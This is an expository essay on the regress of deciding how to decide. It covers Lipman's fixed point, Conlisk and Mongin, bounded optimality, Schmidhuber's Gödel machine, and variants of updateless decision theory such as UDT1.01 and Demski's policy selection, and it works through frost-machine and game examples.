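Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes an agent choosing between $100 and a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. If it considers both answers equally likely, each option is worth $100 on average. Testing the number before choosing would raise the average to $150, so the test is worth up to $50.

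Now suppose the test costs either $10 or $100, again with equal probability. The average cost is $55, so the agent should not test. But if it can find out the cost for $5, it should do that first. Half the time it will learn that the test costs $10, run it and gain $40, which makes the enquiry worth $20 on average. The agent may also be unsure what the enquiry costs, and it could be worth finding that out too.

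In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk uses P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem that also includes the cost of deliberating about P.

1. Finding the best solution to P takes deliberation, which has a cost.
2. An agent that optimises should count every cost, so it should solve F(P), the problem of how much to deliberate about P.
3. Solving F(P) also takes costly deliberation, and F(P) does not include that cost.
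4. The agent should therefore solve F(F(P)), and by the same reasoning each problem leads to another.
5. No problem in the sequence includes the cost of its own solution, so the agent never optimises with all its costs counted.

In 1996 Conlisk knew of only three works that examined the regress in any detail: a 1988 chapter by Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser, Lipman's paper, and Smith's *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* (1991). Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that people do stop at some level, and takes the problem to be explaining what could make stopping there rational.

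The regress about deliberation costs differs from the one in which a program S selects itself. S repeats the same search and never returns an answer, even if there is no penalty for waiting. In the regress about deliberation costs, every level is a new problem, and the agent can act at any time but has no justification for acting at that moment. A time limit makes S stop, but doesn't justify the choice of limit.

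### Does the regress settle down?

An endless sequence of decisions about how to decide is not necessarily a contradiction. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, calls such a regress harmless if the recommendation is the same at every level beyond some point, and vicious if it never settles. He presents a simplified version of a model he developed with Walliser, in which a firm chooses its output according to the wage rate and pays programmers at the same rate to do the calculations.

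To apply the model to the frost machine, suppose that rules with more distinct outputs cost more to use. Without these costs, the machine's best rule is to cover the plants below three degrees and leave them otherwise. With them, "always cover" is better for a forecast of one degree because it gives the same output at a lower cost, and "always leave" is better for a forecast of 20 degrees for the same reason. But a rule that selects "always cover" on cold nights and "always leave" on warm ones also has two distinct outputs, so at the next level a constant rule replaces it too. Mongin shows that under this cost assumption the regress never settles unless the original rule was constant.

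When the forecast is one degree, however, the machine covers the plants at every level. The regress is vicious only because Mongin's test compares rules, not the outputs they lead to. He also acknowledges that the result depends on his assumptions, especially the assumption that the wage rate affects costs at every level.

Mongin considers the objection that every principle of decision leads to a regress, so optimisation is no worse than its rivals. He replies that the routine "optimise up to some level, then keep the result" settles immediately, though it may be very inefficient. Conlisk's similar practical advice to economists is to consider P and F(P) and ignore the rest. If the first hour of thought is worth $50, each further hour is worth half the one before, and an hour costs $10, the agent should think for three hours.

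Conlisk acknowledges that an agent that cannot solve P may be no better at solving F(P), which is often more complicated. He suggests that the agent might learn how long to think by trial and error over many similar problems. This works only if the best amount of thought stays the same from one problem to the next and the problems remain hard enough for the amount to matter.

### Lipman's fixed point

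Lipman extends the sequence until it stops growing, rather than cutting it short. He assumes that an agent always chooses the option that seems best to it, however limited its understanding. Modelling such an agent requires a complete description of how it sees its options, including all its options for thinking further.

The construction starts with the agent's actions, D₀, and a set of states, S₀, that represents its uncertainty about them. Some of these states may be logically impossible. For example, if the 500-digit number is prime, the agent may still consider a state in which it isn't. The next set, D₁, contains every decision procedure that uses computations about S₀. A procedure begins with an action or a computation, and the result of a computation determines whether the agent acts or computes again.

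The agent may be unsure what these procedures cost, so Lipman adds a second set of states, S₁. These states allow new computations, and D₂ contains the procedures that use them. The construction reaches a fixed point when the procedures include every way of investigating the agent's uncertainty about those same procedures.

All the finite levels together are not generally enough. A procedure might perform a computation about S₀, then one that requires S₁, then one that requires S₂, and so on. It would belong to no finite level, because it draws on all of them. Lipman therefore continues into the transfinite ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. The first, ω, comes after every finite number, and ω + 1 comes after ω.

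Let α be an ordinal that, like ω, has no immediate predecessor. Lipman proves that the construction has reached a fixed point at level α exactly when every procedure d available there satisfies

cf(α) > max(ξ, #H_d).

Here cf(α), the cofinality of α, is the length of the shortest sequence of levels below α that eventually reaches or passes every level below α. The number ξ limits how many sets of states a single computation can draw on, and #H_d is the number of different histories of computation that d can produce. If the inequality holds, no procedure can draw on enough levels to reach beyond all those below α.

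A second theorem bounds #H_d. If a computation has at most L possible results, a procedure has at most 1 + L + L² + … histories. For any given size, some ordinal has a larger cofinality, so some level satisfies the inequality and a fixed point always exists. The ordinal ω is enough if ξ is finite, every computation has finitely many possible results, and the number of steps is bounded. An agent with a time budget can meet these conditions, so it doesn't need the higher ordinals.

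Lipman assumes very little about the agent's perceptions. His main requirement is that adding new options doesn't change how the existing ones seem. The argument depends more on the limit ξ. Without it, the agent could test, for each subset of the states, whether the true state was in that subset, and each test would be a separate computation. A set always has more subsets than members, so there would be more procedures than states, and the states could not represent all the uncertainty about the procedures.

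The theorem answers the objection that a model cannot consistently treat an agent as both limited and choosing optimally. If the model describes all the agent's options as they seem to the agent, there is no further level at which the agent could do better by its own judgment. Only the economist who builds the model, not the agent, has to work through the hierarchy.

But the proof does not construct the fixed point or explain how an agent comes to see its options as it does. Lipman takes these perceptions as given, and they may be badly wrong. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The theorem does not guarantee that any option will seem best, either. In the stopping problem from the second section, stopping later always seems better. A programmer would still have to supply the agent's initial evaluation of its options and a method for picking one, so for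 her the theorem moves the regress into that evaluation.

Trammell's *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (2021) takes a similar approach to a different regress. An agent may be unsure which decision theory is correct, then unsure which theory correctly handles that uncertainty, and so on. Suppose two theories assign an act values of 0 and 100, and two theories about how to weigh them give compromise values of 40 and 60. If every further level also shrinks the gap to a fifth of its previous size, the values converge on a single number. If each level includes a theory that doesn't compromise, the gap may never close. This regress arises even if thinking takes no time or effort, so solving it doesn't determine how long the agent should think.

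### Judging each level separately

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that limited agents face anything like Lipman's limit problem, because the effort needed to solve each level rises quickly and the benefit of going up another level soon becomes small. Lipman's point that only the economist works through the hierarchy answers part of this objection, but Thorstad also objects to judging acts solely by the procedures that produced them.

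Thorstad uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Thorstad argues that they may have managed their thinking sensibly, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort. Still, both their answer and their way of reaching it were wrong. A theory on which whatever results from sensible management is rational is inconsistent with this combination of judgments.

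Thorstad therefore judges the act, the deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate separately, each by whether it was the best available option of its kind. At the twelfth order, the best option may be not to deliberate at all. On this view, an act can be rational without an endless series of rational choices behind it. This removes the regress from the definition of rationality, but the agent may not know which option is best at any level, so it may still not know when to stop deliberating.

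Thorstad finds a related gap in Jon Elster's suggestion that an agent should end the regress by satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard. Someone has to set the standard and decide in what order to examine the options, and both decisions can require deliberation.

### A designer who chooses the program

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in 1995 that a designer should choose the agent's program before it runs. Let L_M be the set of programs that a machine M can run, E the class of environments it will face, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

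l\* = the program l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E).

A bounded-optimal program only has to do at least as well as any other program on the same machine, whereas a perfectly rational agent gives the best output in every situation, however much computation this would take. V includes the loss from answering late, so the definition covers a case like Dai's deadline of 10^100 steps. The program itself never has to solve the maximisation.

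Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that sorts mail. Letters arrive one after another, and the machine has to read each handwritten postal code and send the letter to the right bin. Larger neural networks read more accurately but take longer. Suppose the designer has three networks.

| Network | Time per letter | Codes read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 milliseconds | 80% |
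| Medium | 40 milliseconds | 92% |
| Large | 100 milliseconds | 97% |

If every letter must leave within 50 milliseconds, the designer should use the medium network. Suppose instead that each letter is equally likely to leave at any moment in the first 100 milliseconds. The small network alone sorts 72 per cent of letters correctly and the medium one about 55 per cent. Running the small network first and then the medium one gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.5 × 92 = 78 per cent, because a rough answer is ready if the letter leaves early. The designer can work out this sequence once, and the machine then follows it without deciding how long to compute.

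This moves the regress from the agent to the designer. Comparing three networks is easy, but L_M may contain an enormous number of programs. If the designer also has limited time, she has to decide how long to search. Even so, the move can save a lot of time, since an hour of computation at the design stage, spread over ten million letters, adds only 0.36 milliseconds to each. The saving is smaller for an agent that faces its problem only once.

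Exact bounded optimality is also fragile, because a program loses it if another does the same job one step faster. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V\*(l, M, n) be the value of program l on machine M in the worst environment of complexity n, and let kM be a machine k times as fast as M. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

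V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n).

In other words, a fixed speed-up is enough to compensate for any disadvantage of l on sufficiently complex problems.

Russell and Subramanian use this property to deal with unknown deadlines. Suppose the designer has a good program for each of the time budgets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and that larger budgets give results at least as good as smaller ones. The machine runs these programs in order and keeps the latest result. For a deadline T, the smallest budget in the list that is at least T is less than 2T, so all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4T in total. A machine four times as fast can therefore match one designed for a known deadline.

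The agent doesn't have to predict how long it should think if it can tolerate a constant-factor increase in running time. It can't in Dai's problem, because if Omega allows 10^100 steps, box B will be empty if the program needs four times that many on the actual machine.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have since applied bounded optimality to the human mind, under the name "resource rationality". They ask which mental strategy makes the best use of a brain's limited resources. In their account, evolution and learning select the strategy, rather than a designer. This also avoids a regress of conscious decisions, but neither process is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

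### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he introduced in 2003, does its redesigning while it runs. It starts with a program for acting in the world and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial software, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function. The proof searcher may propose any replacement for the machine's software, including for the proof searcher itself. The machine installs the replacement only after proving that

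expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search.

The right-hand side includes every later replacement that the current searcher might find and the time needed to find it. Suppose a new program would yield 60 units of utility, but searching further would probably produce a better one and yield 70 units on balance. The machine should not switch yet, even if its present program yields only 50. It doesn't need to calculate separately how long to search, because continuing to search is one of the two options.

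Schmidhuber's theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes is globally optimal in the sense that starting the replacement has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The proof follows almost directly from the condition for switching. The result holds in the real world only if the axioms also describe the world correctly.

The theorem does not determine how often the machine will switch, and it holds even for a machine that never finds a useful proof and keeps its initial program forever. Such proofs may be very hard to find, because they must show that no future discovery makes further searching worthwhile. Some improvements may also be unprovable in the system, by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

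Even when a proof exists, the search can take too long. One of Schmidhuber's search methods gives a proof-generating program of l bits a fraction of about 2^−l of the available time. If a 100-bit program needs one second to generate the proof, the machine needs about 2^100 seconds, or 4 × 10^22 years. AIXItl's proof search takes similarly long, although it happens before AIXItl starts to act.

Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty if the replacement will also act on proofs. To trust the replacement in general, the machine would have to prove that whatever the replacement proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the machine can do this only for statements it can already prove. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that, in a related logical model, this can prevent an agent from approving even obviously safe changes to itself. Some ways of relaxing the requirement let the agent put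 off an important task forever, because at every step it can prove that a later version will do the task.

The Gödel machine therefore moves the regress to its axioms and its initial proof searcher. Someone has to choose both without a proof that they are the best. The machine may later replace the searcher, but only after the original searcher proves that it should.

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. A coding agent based on a language model edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions. After 80 rounds, its score on the SWE-bench programming benchmark had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. However, success on tests does not show that switching to a new version is better than searching further. The agents also could not edit the rules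 for picking which version to modify.

### Thinking for longer as one of the options

UDT2 also makes further thinking one of the options, but it relies on an estimate, whereas the Gödel machine requires a proof. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, the agent can choose at each interruption to think for another period and ask again later.

Suppose the frost machine has a forecast of one degree, with a 70 per cent chance of frost. Covering the plants now is worth −10. If another hour of calculation would show for certain whether there will be frost, and the electricity costs 1 unit, waiting is worth 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = −8, so the machine should wait. If frost might set in before the hour is over, waiting would also put the plants at risk, and covering them immediately could be better. The machine uses the same comparison to decide what to do and whether to keep calculating.

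This settles part of the problem. Nobody has to fix the total thinking time in advance, and the agent doesn't need a separate theory of when to stop. It also doesn't need a hierarchy of decisions about how to decide, because "ask again later" stands for everything it might decide at later interruptions, including decisions to think further.

But the agent has to estimate the value of decisions it hasn't yet made. Suppose acting is worth 50 now or at any later time, and the agent has nothing more to learn. If waiting is free, a consistent value v for its position must satisfy

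v = max(50, v).

This is true of every v that is at least 50. An agent that believes its position is worth 60 will wait, expecting to collect the 60 later, and may wait forever. If each period of waiting costs 1 unit, the equation becomes v = max(50, v − 1), and its only finite solution is 50. The cost that started the regress then gives the agent a reason to stop. However, Dai doesn't specify how the mathematical intuition works, so its estimates might not satisfy the equation.

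The schedule of interruptions also needs an explanation. If the agent interrupts itself too often, it spends most of its time comparing programs, and if it does so too rarely, it may miss a deadline. It could double the interval each time, which would require only about 40 interruptions in the first trillion steps and give it a chance to act no later than about twice the ideal time. But in Drescher's problem, that might be too late, because the agent may by then have simulated the predictor.

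UDT2 can partly correct a bad schedule. The agent can become any program, including one that thinks for 500 more steps before choosing again, or one that replaces the whole schedule. But it can choose only during an interruption, so someone has to specify in the program beforehand when the first interruption occurs, how the first comparison works and how long that comparison takes.

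## Optimising less than the whole map

UDT1.1 and Kosoy's equation (4′) make the agent ignore its input while it searches. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy also gave two equations that optimise only the output for the input the agent has received. Later proposals improve a policy in small steps or choose one after a short period of thought. These alternatives all save computation, but none guarantees that the agent will follow the best map.

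### One output at a time

The cheaper of Kosoy's two equations is

(5) A(x) = y\*, where y\* is the output y that maximises E[U() | P() begins with "if the input is x, return y and stop"].

For each possible output, the agent supposes that its precursor wrote a program that begins by assigning that output to the input the agent received, and leaves the rest of the program open. It compares only |Y| outputs and doesn't need its own source code. It can still pay in counterfactual mugging, because a predictor who runs a program that begins "if the coin lands tails, pay" will see it pay. But Kosoy notes that an agent that ignores the inputs it did not receive will fail in a large class of problems.

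Suppose two frost machines run the same program at the east and west ends of a long flower bed. One receives the input "east" and the other "west", and they can't communicate. Each can either pull a large sheet over the bed, which works only if both pull, or lay a small blanket over its own end. Both maximise the same utility.

| | West pulls the sheet | West lays a blanket |
|---|---|---|
| East pulls the sheet | 10 | 3 |
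| East lays a blanket | 3 | 6 |

Let s be the probability that the rest of the program pulls the sheet on "west". For the east machine, pulling is worth 10s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + 7s and laying a blanket is worth 3s + 6(1 − s) = 6 − 3s, so it pulls only if s is above 0.3. The opening instruction concerns only "east", so s depends on which programs the machine thinks its precursor might have written. If s is 0.25, the two outputs are worth 4.75 and 5.25, and the machine lays a blanket. The west machine reasons the same way and also lays a blanket, so together they get 6, whereas comparing all four maps would have found the one worth 10.

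Kosoy's other equation fills in the rest of the program:

(6) A(x) = y\*, where y\* is the output y that maximises E[U() | P() = FIRST(x, y, A)].

FIRST(x, y, A) is the agent's own text with the instruction "if the input is x, return y and stop" added at the beginning, so constructing it requires quining again. The east machine's calculation now assumes that the program's output on "west" is the same as A's. Each machine's calculation therefore depends on the other's output.

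However, what A does on "west" depends in turn on what A does on "east". If each machine expects the other to pull the sheet, both pull, and if each expects the other to lay a blanket, both lay blankets. Either pair of expectations would be correct, and equation (6) doesn't determine which pair the machines will have.

Kosoy relied on the common claim that UDT agents in different universes can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome by reasoning about one another. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no agent could do better without another doing worse. If the claim is true, she argued, agents with the same utility function should cooperate easily. She added that the same argument would make it unnecessary to optimise over whole maps in ordinary UDT.

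Dai's two copies are a reason to doubt the claim. They have the same utility function, but under UDT1 they can still both return A and get nothing. They agree about which outcome is best, but each also has to expect the other to aim for it. A designer could add the rule "do your part in the best joint outcome", but the copies would have to compare maps again to find that outcome.

### Equilibria among an agent's instances

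We can treat the agent at each input as a separate player in a game where all players receive the same payoff. An input-output map then gives each player a move. The best map is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change to one player's move that raised the shared payoff would produce a better map.

The converse is false. If both machines lay blankets, either one would lower the payoff from 6 to 3 by pulling the sheet alone, so laying two blankets is also an equilibrium. Both entries have to change together to reach the sheet.

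Checking for an equilibrium takes far less work than finding the best map. For the original frost machine, it means testing sixty single changes instead of 2^60 maps. An agent can also reach an equilibrium by starting from any map and making improvements one at a time. Each change raises the value and there are finitely many maps, so the process must stop. But separate instances can't safely make changes at the same time. If Dai's copies start from the map that returns A on both inputs, each sees that switching to B alone would earn $10. If both switch, both return B and they still get nothing.

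Jessica Taylor (2016) connected such equilibria with causal decision theory in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In a memoryless environment, the agent's policy can depend only on its current input. The absent-minded driver fits this description, and so do Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if the predictor predicts by running a copy of the agent.

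Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if, for each input, every output it might give has the highest expected utility, assuming the agent follows the policy everywhere else. Because the agent may not know which state of the world produced its input, Taylor weights each state by the number of times the agent can expect to be in it, a rule based on the self-indication assumption (SIA). For a driver who continues with probability 2/3, this gives the usual probability of 3/5 of being at the first junction.

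She proved that every best policy is locally optimal. Suppose a policy sometimes returns a on input x, although b would have a higher expected utility. If we shift a tiny amount of probability from a to b, the total gain is approximately proportional to b's advantage in each state that produces x, multiplied by the expected number of visits to that state and summed over those states. This sum is positive, so the original policy was not the best.

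A locally optimal policy can still be a poor one, even with a single input. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Dai changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for exiting at the first junction, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for passing both. The driver should always continue. But if he plans to always exit, he knows he is at the first junction. If he continued, he would reach the second junction, follow his plan by exiting there, and get 0. He therefore has no reason to deviate from the plan, and gets 1 instead of 2.

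UDT1 avoids this mistake because it evaluates each output as if the driver gave it at both junctions. Dai concluded that the causal rule cannot coordinate even decisions made on the same input. Oesterheld's suggested evidential rule coordinates those decisions, but not decisions on different inputs. UDT1 can probably coordinate some decisions on different inputs, though in other cases the agent seems to need UDT1.1.

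Taylor's theorem assumes that things depend on the agent's policy only through exact copies. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) considered predictors and similar agents that are not copies. They asked whether a causal decision theorist could find the policy that is best in advance acceptable, given some set of beliefs about where she is.

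In Newcomb's problem she can. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or a simulation run by the predictor. Compared with taking both boxes, taking only box B gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation, because the predictor then fills the box, and loses $1,000 if she is real. The expected gain is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

More generally, let p be the probability that the agent cooperates and F(p) the probability that another agent does.

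- If F is a polynomial of a suitable kind, the other agent behaves as though it ran a fixed number of simulations and acted on their results.
- If F is merely continuous, a series of such models can approximate it as closely as one likes.
- If F is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, suitable beliefs make every policy that is best in advance acceptable to causal decision theory.

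If F jumps from one value to another, in some cases no reasonable beliefs have this effect. The results also require the other agents to choose independently at different times once their policies are fixed. As in Taylor's theorem, causal decision theory may also accept worse policies, so the agent still needs a way to pick the best.

### Small improvements: UDT1.01

An agent that can't afford to find the best policy can start from the policy it expects to follow and look for small improvements. Diffractor built UDT1.01 on this idea and illustrated it with a surprise game. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if it catches the monster unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is

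0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is largest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625.

The slope of this curve is 0.5 − 2p, so fighting slightly more often helps if p is below 1/4 and hurts if it is above. In UDT1.01, the agent calculates this slope once from its current estimate of p, then fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time and otherwise takes the safe reward. The slope only shows that a small change in p would help, yet the agent commits entirely to one action. Its behaviour should still balance out if it predicts its own actions by a method that learns from its errors. An estimate of 10 per cent would make it fight every time, so the estimate would rise, while an estimate of 40 per cent would make it never fight, so the estimate would fall. The estimates should end up moving slightly above and below 25 per cent, with the agent fighting about a quarter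 of the time.

A logical inductor is meant to supply predictions of this kind. It works like a market in which computer programs trade shares in statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. *Logical Induction* requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a finite sum. If the price of "the agent will fight" stayed at 10 cents while the agent always fought, a trader could keep buying and make unlimited gains, so the price can't stay there. For the same reason, a logical inductor eventually gives a probability of about 10 per cent to "this digit of π is a 7" for distant digits it can't yet calculate. The requirement concerns the long run and barely constrains prices at any early stage.

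Small improvements can lead to a poor equilibrium. In the game with the sheet, if each machine expects the other to pull with a probability below 0.3, both will move towards blankets. Diffractor accepts this risk and expects, without proof, that the method will work well in practice when a policy has a great many entries, because similar methods work well for neural networks.

#### The restriction on environments

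Diffractor limits UDT1.01 to environments in which each choice has a separate influence. Making an output slightly more likely after one history may change the probability of the next observation anywhere else in the game, but the size of that change must not depend on the rest of the policy, which means the relationship must be affine. This restriction excludes the predictor who pays only for a complete match with her hidden list, because the effect of each entry depends on all the others.

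The restriction makes an environment much easier to describe. With five binary rounds, the general case needs about 67 billion probabilities. An affine environment needs 31 × 32 = 992 numbers, because each of the 31 histories has a constant and one influence for each of the 31 policy entries. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* estimates that roughly 64 numbers are enough if we track only each choice's effect on present expected utility, without working out how that effect comes about. These last two counts still grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

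Even when probabilities are affine, the agent may not be able to optimise each choice separately. In the surprise game, for example, the probabilities are affine but the expected utility contains p². This is why UDT1.01 is designed to find small improvements rather than the best policy.

The restriction also helps with early commitments. An environment that rewards one exact policy and punishes every departure would tie the agent forever to the policy that looked best under its first beliefs. Diffractor requires every policy in an affine environment to produce valid probabilities. This limits the total influence that later choices can have on any earlier observation, because too much influence would let some policy push a probability above one or below zero. The agent can then concentrate on its current situation most of the time.

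#### Plannable and unplanned observations

A frost machine's forecast is a plannable observation, because a table can list a response to it in advance. An unplanned observation is information that affects the agent's choice but has no entry in the table. While it thinks, the machine may estimate tonight's frost damage or guess what it would do on some other forecast. These results determine which table it prefers, so they can't all be entries in that table.

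The agent could enlarge its table to cover the results of its own calculations, but evaluating the larger table would produce further results that the table doesn't cover. An agent therefore has to respond to some of its own thinking without having planned how, so it couldn't follow a theory that required it to update on nothing.

UDT1.01 is an algorithm for using the unplanned results. A rule can assign to each plannable observation a mixture of algorithms for handling the unplanned ones. Diffractor claims that, for any such rule and at any plannable observation, adding a little UDT1.01 to the mixture does at least as well as adding the same amount of any other algorithm. This result is strong, but it concerns small changes. It doesn't rule out a poor equilibrium, because UDT1.01's recommendation depends on what the agent expects itself to do elsewhere. For example, two machines that both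 expect blankets can still both lay them.

An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, so it also has to decide which beliefs to use. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, it should use its present beliefs for the effects of an output on the future. For effects on its past, such as a predictor's earlier decision, it should use the beliefs of the earlier self that the decision affected. For effects on a branch that didn't happen, it should use the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch it was in. In counterfactual mugging, this is the agent just before it learned how the coin had landed. Later selves no longer care about the other branch, and earlier ones would have preferred to wait for more information.

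These rules aren't absolute. If the present stakes turn out to be far larger than the agent expected when it made its plan, they can outweigh that plan.

The case for waiting assumes that the value of committing to an action now is no larger than the value the agent now expects its later self to assign to that action if it waits. Diffractor calls this assumption dubious. It fails if a weak opponent can see a commitment made now but can't work out what the agent will decide later, as in Drescher's problem. It also fails if the later self's estimates are predictably wrong. UDT1.01 includes a correction for such cases, but the correction needs an estimate of the later self's mistakes.

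Diffractor calls the assumptions behind the optimality claim "concerningly strong" and reports that a logical inductor could not simply be plugged into the algorithm. One difficulty is that the agent needs sensible beliefs about exponentially many situations. The fifth post in the sequence explains how to extract such beliefs from an inductor, but this was not enough to make the inductor work with the algorithm. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence's page lists only five.

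### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Abram Demski's method of policy selection, which he set out in 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, does use a logical inductor. The candidates are programs, and the results of the agent's further thinking are their input. The agent runs the inductor for a small number of stages, f(n), and uses the resulting beliefs to choose the program p with the highest value of

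E[U | the agent's policy is p].

The agent then continues running the inductor to stage n, gives the chosen program the resulting probabilities and acts on the program's output. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent with time for a million stages chooses its program after about 20. On rare occasions the agent instead picks a program at random, which is called exploration, to learn about programs it would otherwise never try.

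As in Drescher's problem, the agent may have to choose before it learns too much. Take logical counterfactual mugging. If a distant digit of π is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she pays $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $100. When the agent gives the even case a probability of e, a policy of paying has an expected gain of

10,000(1 − e) − 100e dollars,

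which is positive as long as e is below about 0.99. Suppose the digit is even and the agent needs 300 stages to calculate it.

| Stages before choosing | Probability of "even" | Expected gain from paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.995 | −$49.50 | refuse |
| 100 | 0.5 | $4,950 | pay |
| 500 | 1 | −$100 | refuse |

The early probability is invented, but a logical inductor could assign it. At stage 5, the traders may not yet have corrected an arbitrary starting price. At stage 500, the agent's belief is accurate, so it refuses. Only at the intermediate stage does the agent have sensible beliefs without knowing the digit.

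A function f that grows more slowly would let the agent pay when the digit is easier to calculate, but the agent would also take longer to reach reasonable policies in general. Demski considers this a real trade-off and gives no principle for choosing f. He calls the method a "dirty trick", though one that solves more problems than any other he knew of.

Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would not be good enough for the agent to recognise them. Several years later, Richard Ngo proposed an additional stage, in which the agent uses an even shorter run of the inductor to decide how to use the short run. Martín Soto answered that more stages protect the agent from knowing too much, but leave more of the decision to a first stage with very little knowledge. He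 thinks the dilemma has no general solution, because an agent can't know which information to ignore without having thought about that information, unless the agent happens to start with the right beliefs.

Demski replied to Ngo that the agent should respect human intuitions about what to ignore. The agent may hand control to beings that people don't believe exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little. If Soto and Demski are right, someone has to choose f for the particular world the agent will act in.

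Paul Christiano pointed out that policy selection closely resembles UDT2. Demski answered that his method can be defined precisely and that f determines how much the agent learns before it chooses. However, the agent's choice of program is final. That program may look for better policies and imitate them, but nothing guarantees this. Demski's later paper *Understanding Trust* examines the wider question of which properties of an agent persist over time, and sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

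#### The troll bridge

Demski also described a problem in which no choice of f seems to help. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. A troll destroys the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses because of exploration, so the agent should plainly cross on purpose.

Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". If the agent had a proof of Q when it chose its policy, it would cross only when exploring. The troll would then destroy the bridge whenever the agent crossed, so Q would be true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true". By Löb's theorem, which also explains why the two FairBots cooperate, it can therefore prove Q itself. Once it finds this proof, it stays put and gets 5. If f grows more slowly, the agent only finds the proof later.

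Demski had not checked the proof in detail. Christiano doubted it and suggested considering a trader that has 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth and is determined to cross. Demski thought the trader would lose its money as soon as the inductor found the proof, at least if proving a statement immediately raises its price to $1, but he agreed that the argument needed closer checking.

### Coordination between agents that choose early

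By 2019 Demski had become more critical of UDT itself. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argued that thinking for longer is a kind of updating, so a theory in which agents do not update has no natural way to let them think. UDT2 would work if the agent's early beliefs at least reflected how poor they were, but logical inductors do not guarantee this.

He also saw a problem when several updateless agents meet. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly commits to going straight wins against an opponent who reacts to the commitment. An updateless agent therefore wants the option of committing first. If both agents want this, they enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which they have less and less time to choose a policy, although choosing a policy takes more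 computation than choosing an action.

Agents usually learn which equilibrium to expect from real or imagined experience with one another. Two agents that choose before observing anything lack this experience. They could imagine playing the game many times, but repeated games have a great many equilibria, including bad ones.

Demski thought that a single agent could still coordinate with itself, since all its instances can start from the same beliefs. Nesov was less sure, because the instances may have different amounts of computing power or be working on different problems. Suppose the east machine has 1,000 steps and the west machine has 200. If choosing a map together takes 100 steps, both can finish and pull the sheet. If it takes 500, the west machine runs out of time and may lay a blanket while its partner pulls, which is worth only 3. A shared stage therefore has to be short enough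 for the instance with the least computing power, so the others must choose knowing less than they could.

Nesov suggested giving the instances the same values and letting them coordinate as unrelated agents would. The instances would not need to reason identically, but they would need a general method of cooperation between different agents, which Demski found missing. Nesov wrote that he was "utterly confused" about how to define values that would work this way.

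In the discussion of Demski's criticisms, one commenter defended a version of UDT that searches for proofs about what each of its actions would achieve. Dai asked whether a human playing chicken against such an agent should swerve if the agent had enough computing power to simulate the human. He said he would not, because the agent would foresee this and swerve. The commenter conceded that a human who trusts the agent's proof system can win this way. Another participant argued that games with several players have no best strategy, because a strategy's success depends on which other players exist. He still thought UDT had solved part of the problem and that researchers should try to extend that part.

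Demski still thought that agents should be updateless about ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed, but he suggested that they might have to learn from experience to be updateless about the results of their own calculations. While working on UDT1.01, Diffractor reached a similar view, that an agent has to find out what kind of world it is in before it can make good plans for situations it has not yet met.
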